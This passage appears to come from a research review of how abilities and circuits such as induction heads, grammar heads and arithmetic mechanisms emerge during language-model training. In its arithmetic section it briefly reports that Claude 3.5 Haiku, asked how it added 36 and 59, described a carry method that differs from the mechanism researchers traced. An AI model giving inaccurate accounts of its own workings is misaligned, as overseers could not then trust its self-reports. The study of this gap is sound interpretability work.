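Du and colleagues reanalysed the two exams using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options equal probability. This is good evidence that the choice of score does not create every threshold. Learning the multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation either, because a reading test with a similar format showed no threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the exams show one because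 they are harder.

The word problems are closer to reasoning, but the researchers don't report the same check for them. The model wrote out its steps, but the researchers scored only its final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could explain that threshold.

The threshold is also based on few training runs. Only three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained long enough to get past it. The other 28 stayed near chance on all four datasets. As the loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed "gradually" rather than jumping. The result is therefore evidence that improvement starts late, and is compatible with slow learning afterwards.

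*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similar evidence in a small experiment that trained transformers of several sizes on an artificial recall task. Larger models acquired the abilities it tracked after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at about the same loss, roughly 0.065 for one and slightly over 0.1 for another. In one version of the experiment, the smallest model acquired an ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did. The task is too simple to show whether language models in general have a threshold like the one at 2.2. The value itself won't carry over to different text or tokenizers, because loss depends on both.

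### One run or hundreds?

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the runs with many random seeds and found that the results often fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures.

| Task | Runs per setting | What separated the two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | Whether the model could add 40-digit numbers after training on at most 35 digits |
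| Counting | 250 | Whether it could count through 60 numbers after training on at most 30 |
| Multiple choice | 80 | Whether it gave a valid option at all |
| Grammar | 80 | Which of two rules it used to turn statements into questions |

When scores from different training runs fall into two clusters, gradual change can look sudden. For example, at five increasing model sizes, a run might have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task perfectly, and otherwise learn nothing. With one run at each size, the most likely result is failure at the two smallest sizes and success at the two largest. Averaging hundreds of runs at each size would show the score rising in a straight line.

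Zhao and colleagues found much the same on addition. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more smoothly. A graph with one run per size could show a sharp jump or steady progress, depending on the seed. There was also a real threshold at three layers, or two attention heads per layer, where successful runs abruptly began to appear, but most runs succeeded only at well above that size.

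Two clusters remained when the researchers also scored each addition by the model's loss on its worst token, a measure that changes continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce the clusters.

For their experiment on full-scale models, Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters instead of repeating the pretraining. They reset the last attention layer and the output weights to random values, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, some of the smaller models scored almost zero, which is worse than guessing, because they did not answer with one of the options. Others scored 25% or more, and all the larger models scored around or above chance. So the models differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, and we can't conclude from this result whether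 knowledge or reasoning appears in the same way.

In the grammar experiment, a model could fail by learning the wrong rule. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules fit all the questions in the training data. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, as if they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. More capacity made the models more consistent but did not ensure that they learned the right rule.

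These results complicate the idea of a loss threshold. In the multiple-choice experiment, training loss across the 80 runs formed a single cluster, while MMLU scores formed two. So two models near a threshold can have similar average losses but different abilities. Du and colleagues would probably not have noticed this, because they had only one run at each of the three model sizes whose loss fell below 2.2.

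### What changes inside when a score jumps?

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training, so their clusters don't show how quickly any one model learned. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia models through training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Among models of the same size, the timing varied from seed to seed. If models learn abruptly at random times, stopping them all at the same step will leave some with the ability and some without, which could explain some of Zhao and colleagues' clusters.

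In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues show in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a nonlinear measure, so a steady change in a model can look more sudden than it is. If the right token's logit rises steadily from 5 below its only rival's to 5 above, its probability goes from 0.7% to 99.3%, with most of the increase in the middle 40% of that time. But this effect is far too small to turn a steady rise over the whole run into a jump that takes under 1% of it. Something in these models changed quickly, at least for the examples tested. Each task consisted of a single example, and the researchers note that the timing varies slightly between examples, so an average over many would rise less abruptly.

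To find the cause, they took attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token, from the checkpoint just after a jump and forced the checkpoint just before it to use them. Changing the 16 most influential heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. The researchers chose those heads by their effect on the same example, which makes the test easier to pass. Still, the result suggests that a sudden jump can be the last step in a longer learning process. Before the jump, the model seems to have had much of the machinery for the task and to have lacked only the ability to attend to the right tokens.

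However finely it is graded, a test score can't show which mechanism produced a model's answers. It doesn't even show whether the model remembered an answer or worked it out, unless the test rules out memorisation, as the 40-digit sums do. A jump that persists under several continuous scores and in many runs is good evidence that a model's behaviour changed quickly, but much weaker evidence about which mechanism replaced which inside the model. Barez and colleagues take a similar view in their 2026 survey. They conclude that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that which of the rest reflect a change of mechanism is still an open question.

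## When do known circuits appear in real language models, and how fast?

To find out when a circuit forms, researchers work out how it operates in a finished model, then look for it in earlier checkpoints. They have done this most often with the induction circuit. On the sequence A B … A, its previous-token head records at B that the preceding token was A. At the second A, its induction head uses that record to attend to B and copy it, which raises B's logit.

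The two heads have to be in different layers because the second uses the first head's output. Unlike a stored phrase, the circuit works for any A and B, even in a random string that no training text contained.

### A narrow window early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked this circuit in 34 transformers. They also measured in-context learning, which here means how much better a model predicts later tokens in a text than earlier ones. Their score was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

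The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, meaning the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. It stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for a large model is perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. The change caused a visible bump in the average loss.

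Predictions for individual words changed as one would expect if the model had started to copy from earlier text. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the model got better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

This timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the design of the network. Normally, a head decides where to attend by comparing the current position with a "key" calculated from each earlier position. In their "smeared key" design, the key for position j is a mixture of its own key and the one before it:

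new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. The key at B now contains information about A, so the circuit no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer transformers, which otherwise never develop much in-context learning, did so with smeared keys. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier than usual.

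When the researchers switched off induction heads in small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their full-scale models, and only 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledge that a broader change may have happened in the window. For instance, the models might have learned to make one layer build on another, which would help induction heads and many other circuits form at once.

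Induction heads also don't account for everything that people call in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that the ability of 12 language models to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on function vector heads, which encode the task. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed their role during training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one. If so, training sometimes replaces one circuit with another, which is different from replacing memorised text.

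### What sets the timing?

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens depends on how developers train the model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* varied the batch size B, the number of text passages per training step, and the context size C, the number of tokens per passage. The number of steps before induction heads start to form was close to

573,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

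Model size made no significant difference in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps for the circuit to form with a batch size of 16, and about 780 steps with a batch size of 512. By then, the model has seen about 46 million tokens with the smaller batch and about 407 million with the larger one. A larger batch can therefore make a circuit form after fewer steps but more tokens, so it is risky to compare token counts between models trained differently.

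How abruptly induction heads strengthen depends partly on the training text. The researchers selected passages with more or fewer repeated word pairs and kept everything else the same. More repetition made the heads strengthen faster but didn't significantly change when they started. With very little repetition, the heads never formed.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found a sharp change, in a small experiment with a cleaner task. Transformers had to pick one of two labels by looking back at examples in their input. Their accuracy stayed at 50% for a while, then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. They did equally well on new examples and new pairs of labels, so memorising the training sequences can't explain the result.

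### Syntax arrives in a burst

Models can also gain abilities other than copying quickly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a masked language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may connect "nests" to "ugly" and another may connect "nests" to "builds".

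These heads appeared almost entirely within a brief period, at about the same point in three runs with different random seeds. The loss fell steeply at the same time, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps of a planned million. Soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling steeply, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The changes remained sharp when Chen and colleagues used continuous scores, so all-or-nothing grading did not cause the sharpness.

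The researchers tested whether the grammar heads were necessary by adding a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended strongly to a grammatically related word. The specialised heads did not form, and the model did not learn to handle complex grammar. This is better evidence than an ablation in a finished model, because it shows that the structure matters while the model is learning. However, the test does not isolate the specialised heads, since the penalty discourages the use of attention to link related words in any head.

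The experiment also revealed competition between strategies. With the penalty on, the loss dropped early at a different point, around 6,000 steps, which suggests that the model was learning some other strategy sooner. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs. Encouraging the grammar heads throughout training helped at first but hurt later. A circuit that forms early and fast is therefore not always the best one for the model to use.

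### A circuit built slowly from existing parts

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, found a much slower change in a 70-million-parameter model, the smallest Pythia model they could study in detail. One of its neurons is active on German text and inactive on English. Neurons in later layers detect the start of common German phrases and predict the next token, but in the finished model many of them depend on the German neuron. Combining the two signals is useful because the same few letters can begin a German phrase and an unrelated English word.

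Both parts formed early, around checkpoint 10, and at first worked independently. The model could already complete the German phrases, and switching off the German neuron made almost no difference. Over the rest of training, completing the phrases depended increasingly on the neuron, until switching it off more than doubled the loss on them. On German text in general, the increase in loss from removing the neuron grew from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100. If the researchers numbered the public Pythia checkpoints from zero, those two checkpoints fall at about 21 billion and 190 billion tokens, more than half the run apart.

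Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit, meaning a circuit whose components are circuits the model had already learned. It is one of the clearest cases of a circuit forming gradually in a language model, and it counts against the idea that every circuit forms suddenly.

However, it doesn't show that a circuit replaced stored patterns. The phrase detectors are about as close to stored patterns as a circuit can be, and they remained in the model but came to depend on context. The model also barely improved on the phrases during this change. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the German neuron keeps the phrase detectors from responding mistakenly to other text, but they don't know why the circuit forms.

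They chose phrases for which the German neuron mattered a lot, so the result may not hold for most phrases. They also caution that the fast early stage might be an artefact of the warm-up, the first steps of training, when developers usually raise the learning rate from a very low starting value. This model did much of its learning during that period. The warm-up doesn't explain the other two cases, because Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that matched their window, and BERT's warm-up ended at 10,000 steps, well before its grammar heads appeared.

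Some early structure also disappeared during training. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that could tell German from English well at some point, but most lost this ability within a few checkpoints. Removing these neurons made little difference to the model's predictions even while they could distinguish the two languages.

### The algorithm stays while its parts change

Most studies of circuits examine one finished model, so they can't show whether a circuit lasts after it forms. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task.

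They looked most closely at unfinished sentences that mention two people and then one of them again. If John and Mary have gone shopping and the text continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The finished circuit works roughly like this:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this information to steer attention away from "John".
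3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "John".

Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion, just before or along with success on the task. Induction heads also contributed to a second task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. This suggests that models reuse the same type of head, though the two tasks may depend on different individual heads.

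The heads then kept changing. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function late in training, just as another head took it up. Performance barely changed, and Tigges and colleagues found that the contribution of each step in the name circuit stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed. The procedure therefore stayed the same while the heads carrying it out changed.

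Above a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks sooner. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were slower than the middle-sized ones. Tigges and colleagues see the similar timing across sizes as support for Michaud's theory, since all the models were trained on the same text, which contained each skill equally often. The support is weak, because the formula for induction heads gives the same result without assuming quanta.

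In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found the same turnover in larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to a typical other position. The first induction heads to form and those present at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. In OLMo, the difference came from heads that became induction heads late in training. In the other two models, some strong early heads also no longer counted as induction heads by the end.

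The early heads changed in different ways. In Pythia, removing the ones that later dropped out lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points when they first formed, but made no difference at the end of training. In OLMoE, one early head stopped meeting the definition of an induction head and instead detected earlier occurrences of the current token, which the circuit also needs. It still seemed to be part of the circuit, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3 points, though the model by then got only about 4 to 5% of the test right.

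### Copying heads and attention sinks

Xu also dated the appearance of attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads learn to put the surplus on the first token of the text, which is called an attention sink.

| Model | Length of run | At least three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 300 billion tokens | by 6 billion | by 300 billion |
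| OLMo 1B | 3,048 billion | by 23 billion | by 264 billion |
| OLMoE | 5,117 billion | by 20 billion | by 419 billion |

Each figure is the first checkpoint at which Xu detected the change, out of ten or fewer per model. For OLMoE, 20 billion tokens is the earliest checkpoint its developers released, so the induction heads could have formed much earlier. In OLMo, two of the three heads in the final circuit had qualified by 10 billion tokens.

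Xu describes the growth of sinks as a sharp phase transition in OLMo and a gradual ramp in the other two models. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks went from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion. But the checkpoints are spaced roughly logarithmically, so later gaps cover far more training. During the main rise, the average increase per billion tokens was nearly identical in all three models:

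| Model | Interval | Rise in share of sinks | Rise per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 to 80 billion tokens | 35 points | 0.48 points |
| OLMo 1B | 117 to 264 billion | 63 points | 0.43 points |
| OLMoE | 20 to 104 billion | 39 points | 0.46 points |

These measurements don't show whether OLMo changed abruptly within its interval. The finding that sinks spread long after induction heads appear is better supported, because the timing differs more than tenfold in OLMo and OLMoE. In Pythia, the first sinks appeared at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, and only their later spread was slow. The measurements also cover only one training run of each model.

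### Learning to choose a label

The most complex circuit researchers have dated this way lets a model learn labels from its prompt. Suppose a prompt lists several sentences, each followed by an invented label: "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. A capable model will label a new complaint "bar", although the word never had that meaning in its training text.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, worked out how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters label a new sentence using labelled examples in the prompt. At each label, heads in the middle layers record the class of the sentence before it. When the model reaches the new sentence, heads in later layers attend to labels whose recorded class matches and copy them. This resembles induction, but matches classes instead of identical tokens. Another signal indicates whether any label has appeared more than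 once. If none has, the later heads attend mostly to the attention sink, and the model tends not to output a label.

They then tested for these abilities in checkpoints of OLMo-2 at two sizes. Both runs lasted about 4 trillion tokens.

| Ability | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a label that has repeated | Present at 21 billion tokens | Present at 42 billion tokens |
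| Withhold a label when none has repeated | Appears between 315 and 839 billion | Present at 42 billion |
| Choose a label by the class of the sentence | Never | By 630 billion |

Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit assembles in a fixed order, because each part depends on the one before. That seems likely for copying and choosing by class. But neither model showed the full sequence. The smaller one never reached the last stage, and the larger one already had the first two stages at its earliest checkpoint. Each result is also based on 30 prompts.

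The order may also depend on the training data. When Gao and Gao trained a tiny transformer from scratch, the signal that controls withholding formed only if the training data penalised the model for choosing a label when none had repeated. The model learned to match by class even without that penalty, so a model does not always need to learn withholding first.

Model size mattered more here than in the simpler tasks. The larger model could withhold labels after 42 billion tokens, while the smaller one needed at least 315 billion and never learned to choose by class. Results from simple circuits that appear at the same time in every model may therefore not extend to circuits for harder tasks.

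### Does copying come fast and combining slowly?

The induction circuit combines two attention heads, yet it forms in a small part of the training run. It therefore doesn't fit neatly with the idea that models learn simple copying quickly and combine circuits slowly. BERT's grammar heads and its grammatical ability also appeared close together.

How quickly a circuit forms may depend more on how much it lowers the loss than on how many parts it has. Induction heads and grammar heads both lowered the loss steeply as they formed. Training adjusts weights roughly in proportion to their effect on the loss, so a large benefit should speed up a circuit's growth. The German circuit brought no visible benefit and grew slowly. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that only rearrange what a model has already learned may develop differently from those that improve its predictions. The hypothesis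 is reasonable, but it rests mainly on one circuit in one very small model.

The studies also used different measures. Olsson and colleagues scored what a head attends to, while Quirke and colleagues measured how much worse the model's predictions get without a neuron. A component can work long before the model's predictions depend on it, as the German neuron shows. Researchers would need to apply both measures to the same circuits to find out whether some really form more slowly than others.

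Checkpoint spacing also limits the evidence. Most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, which is nearly as long as the whole period in which induction heads form. Induction heads have probably already formed by the first OLMo-2 checkpoints that Gao and Gao used, so those checkpoints can show that a model copies but not how quickly it learned to. The smaller OLMo-2 model learned to withhold labels between two checkpoints 524 billion tokens apart, 13% of the run. The ability could have appeared in a day of training or grown throughout that interval.

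A head can also change before it forms a recognisable circuit. For Pythia's strongest induction head, Xu measured how much the head's output varied across different inputs. This variation rose about tenfold between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, when the head did not yet attend to the tokens it would later copy. It attended to them weakly at 1.1 billion training tokens and very strongly by 6.3 billion. The early change might have prepared the head for induction or served an unrelated function.

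### Why few of these circuits count as reasoning

Induction heads repeat what the text has already stated. Grammar heads and German phrase detectors help a model predict well-formed text, but they don't draw conclusions from facts. The name circuit is a little closer to reasoning because it eliminates one candidate and picks the other, and completing a range of years requires some knowledge of numerical order. Choosing a label by class is more flexible, since the model has to classify a sentence it has never seen. But Gao and Gao found no step in this task that resembles working out a rule. The model looked up a class it could already recognise, and it failed when the labels depended on something it did not represent in a usable form, such as whether a count was odd or even.

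These circuits could still be part of reasoning. A model that solves a problem in writing has to retrieve names, numbers and earlier results from its own text, and copying heads are an obvious way to do it. To show that models reason this way, researchers would have to disable those heads and check whether the reasoning fails.

The choice of tasks explains much of the gap. Researchers need a task that small models can perform, with a clear right answer and a known circuit, and few reasoning tasks meet all three conditions. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. A model might then change its method during training, as well as the heads that carry it out, and the stability they found in simple circuits would not apply.

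## Does arithmetic in language models move from memory to an algorithm?

Arithmetic is closer to reasoning than copying a name is, and every problem has one right answer, so researchers can check a model's answers to thousands of problems. It is also the most direct test of gradual replacement, because the possible mechanisms should look different inside the model and lead to different mistakes.

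| Mechanism | What switching off one part should damage | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A few particular sums | Arbitrary answers to sums the model has not stored |
| Set of heuristics | A family of sums, such as those with answers between 150 and 180 | Answers that fit some of the rules but not others |
| Exact algorithm | Every sum that needs the missing step | Results of a failed step, such as a missed carry |

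Like most of the two-hop experiments, the arithmetic experiments below make the model answer immediately, in a single forward pass (one run through its layers). A model that writes out its working makes a new pass for every token, so it can add long numbers one digit at a time. Most of the models tested are at least two years old, so their error rates don't show what current models can do.

### The arithmetic circuit

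Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open models: Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", covering the four basic operations on numbers from 0 to 300, and kept only problems whose answer is a single token.

To find the circuit, they used causal tracing. For example, they copied the output of one attention head or MLP from a run on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68, which the model got right. If this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other problem's answer, 38, more likely, that component mattered. They tested every head and MLP this way and averaged the effects over many problems.

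In the smaller Llama model, six of the 1,024 attention heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, one copies the second number, and one copies the operation. From about the middle of the network onwards, the MLPs at that position produce the answer.

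The researchers then replaced the output of each component outside the circuit with its average. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 (the whole model averaged out) to 1 (the model left intact), and the circuit scored 0.96 on average. The score measures how close the right answer's logit comes to the highest one, so 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit got 96% of answers right. The circuit still contained every MLP, which makes a high score less surprising. Faithfulness also stayed high when they kept only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers, which is more informative.

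That leaves 3,200 neurons for each operation. There are 90,601 possible additions of numbers from 0 to 300, so the model can't have one neuron for each. To find out what the neurons do, the researchers plotted each one's activity against the two numbers in the problem. They sorted the patterns into five types:

| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
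| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The answer is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits appear in certain places | The tens digit of the answer is 6 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Several results | The answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers | The answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

In total, 91% of the neurons matched at least one type. That figure somewhat overstates how well the types describe the neurons, because a match required only 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and those the type's rule covers, and the researchers devised the types after looking at the neurons.

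Nikankin and colleagues describe these heuristics as memorised rules, but the rules are not specific to single training examples. A rule for answers between 150 and 180 works for any subtraction with an answer in that range, including problems that never appeared in the training text.

The operations also share many neurons. For any two operations, about 54% of the neurons on at least one list were on both. Since the lists are equally long, each operation shares roughly 70% of its important neurons with any other. Two random selections of this size would share less than 2%, so the overlap suggests reuse, though a neuron could still serve different functions in different operations. Nikankin and colleagues consider the overlap low and analyse each operation separately.

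### From 226 − 68 to 158

Three neurons in the smaller Llama model show how separate rules can lead to one answer. One is active when the second number is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is. Neurons like this, which depend on only one of the numbers, often supply information to later layers rather than directly favouring particular answers. Another neuron is active when the answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The third is active when the answer ends in 8 and raises the logits of numbers with that ending.

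The last two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, so the model needs other rules to choose among them. For example, a neuron for answers between 130 and 160 would single out 158. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest, so no neuron has to calculate the answer by itself.

If this account is right, switching off a heuristic should mainly affect the problems it covers. When the researchers switched off the neurons for one addition heuristic at a time, average accuracy fell to 56% on sums that the heuristic covered and 86% on other sums. The loss was only partial because several heuristics support each answer. Switching off neurons from many of the heuristics that apply to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't.

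The model's mistakes are harder to explain. Slightly more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors. The heuristics raised the right answer's logit less on the failed problems, but the difference was small, and the comparison covered only 50 problems of each kind.

### How the heuristics develop

Nikankin and colleagues then asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They used Pythia because its developers had published checkpoints, and examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. They report three findings:

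- The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had the same role grew gradually over training.
- At earlier checkpoints, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. The others mattered less and slowly became redundant.
- At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. If the model had also had a separate memorised table, it should still have been able to answer some problems.

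They conclude that the heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace another mechanism. This supports the idea that models learn gradually by building small components, but it contradicts the claim that these components replace memorised answers.

The evidence against displacement doesn't cover the first 16% of training. The analysis starts at step 23,000, after about 48 billion tokens, because no earlier checkpoint was good at arithmetic. But a model that had memorised a few common sums would also have scored badly, so a memorisation stage could have begun and ended before the first measurement.

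At the end of training, Pythia got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. It did better on division, at 75%, but about half of the division problems have the answer 0. The researchers analysed only correct answers, so their account of subtraction covers about one problem in 25.

The gradual rise in the first finding is also partly a result of how overlap is measured. Overlap with the final checkpoint has to reach 100% at the end, so it would rise even if the number of heuristics stayed constant while neurons exchanged roles. The third finding doesn't completely rule out memorised answers either. Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers on some false sums and found that memorised answers relied on the same neurons as real addition, so switching off those neurons damaged both.

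### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes something closer to an algorithm in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and the same Pythia model. The models added numbers from 0 to 99, with a short instruction added to the prompt. Under these easier conditions, GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right, compared with 23% in the other study.

They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, a spiral that goes around as it moves forward. The position along the spiral gives the number's approximate size, and the position around it gives properties that repeat, such as the last digit. The full description uses four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

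helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The bracket contains nine values, one for size and two for each circle, and the matrix C converts them into the model's own internal numbers. The model could then add by rotation, as the modular addition network does. For 36 + 59, the angles would be:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it shows about the answer |
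|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The size value distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle, the largest circle and the size value would be enough to identify a number, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a small error could turn 95 into 96. The smaller circles help to prevent this. Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated that using size alone, by adding along the best-fitting straight line in GPT-J, would give the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, whereas the model itself was right over 80% of the time.

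To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted information about the right one. Inserting the model's complete internal state for that number raised the right answer's logit by 8.34. Inserting only the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, more than the 6.13 from a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

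In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark know the inputs and outputs of layers 14 to 18, but they could not isolate the rotation, so they don't know whether these layers use the trigonometric identities. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happened in Llama 3.1, and they think that model probably uses additional methods.

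GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with errors in how it reads the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common in sums that require a carry, so missed carries probably don't explain the answers that were 10 too low. They also found that the model gives high logits to the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer, which have the same last digit. A set of heuristics could fail in the same way if its last-digit rules worked but its range rules were too weak.

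### An approximate path and a last-digit path

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLPs that was built from features, units that are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They followed how the features affected one another, then checked the main steps by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

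Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get an answer near 92. The other combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic would give 92.

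The last-digit path contains a small memorised table of one-digit sums. A single step can't replace that table, because a feature's input adds a separate contribution from each number. Suppose a feature is active whenever two digits add up to 5, so its input is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four digits, so their combined input is also positive. At least one of them must then have a positive input, and the feature will respond to a wrong sum. The model therefore needs an intermediate step that recognises particular pairs of digits.

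Such a table has features of both memory and an algorithm. The entry for 6 and 9 is a stored fact, but it helps with 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of numbers from 0 to 99. A model can therefore generalise by reusing small memorised facts. This may be one reason language models get worse at arithmetic when researchers remove weights associated with memorisation.

The same entry is also active in text other than written sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence of reuse, because the same component added the same digits in a very different text, and replacing it changed the answer as expected.

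Claude can also use a sum as an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the answer 9 more likely by default, but they also provide an input to the multiplication that gives 27.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had traced a different one. A model's explanation of an immediate answer is therefore poor evidence of how it produced that answer. Working written before an answer is different, because the model can use it in later passes.

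### Are these three accounts of one mechanism?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but for short sums the two descriptions overlap more than this division suggests. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 can respond to every answer ending in 8, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a heuristic. A neuron that takes input from the size value or the largest circle can respond to answers within a range. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. Claude's two paths fit both descriptions, since one handles approximate size and the other handles a repeating property.

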